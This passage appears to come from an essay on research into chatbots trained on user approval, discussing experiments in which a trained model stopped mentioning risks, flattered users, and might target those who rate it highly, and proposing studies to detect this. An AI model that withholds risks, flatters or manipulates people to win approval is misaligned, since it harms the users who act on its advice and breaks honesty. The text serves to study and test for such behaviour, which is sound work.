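A chatbot needs people to act on what it tells them, unlike a machine that can inject someone by force. In the advice setting, more users chose the harmful action after the trained model stopped mentioning the risks. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and others in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. This caution gives people some protection against a chatbot that justifies its advice badly, but less against one that has learned which justifications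 they like.

The simulated advice was about as bad for the person receiving it as the heroin in the fable. Researchers have measured far milder effects in real people, partly because they chose low-risk subjects or blocked harmful replies. Averages could also hide serious harm to a few people. If 2% of users became 2 points less satisfied with their lives on a seven-point scale and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.04 points, which a study of a thousand people would probably miss. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI were affected more. But their chatbot flattered everyone in its group, so they couldn't have seen what happens when a model learns to target particular people.

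### Evidence that would support the stronger claim

None of these studies tested the fable's stronger claim, that a system would use its understanding of people to devise a harmful way of pleasing them that nobody had suggested. Researchers could look for this by repeating the therapy experiment with users who never mention a harmful option, and checking whether the model's first harmful suggestion came before training had rewarded anything like it. If so, the model had probably inferred that users would like it. If the suggestions developed gradually from mild ones that had earned good ratings, trial and error would be enough to explain them.

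A company could also run a safer version with real users, limited to subjects such as sleep and spending. It would train one copy of a chatbot on ratings given straight after a reply, and another on similar people's judgments of the advice a month later, much as Anderson and colleagues propose. If training on approval leads to harmful ways of pleasing people, the first copy should get better immediate ratings but leave its users worse off after a month, and the difference should grow as training continues. The company would also have to check individual users to see whether the first copy gave its worst advice to those who rated it most highly.
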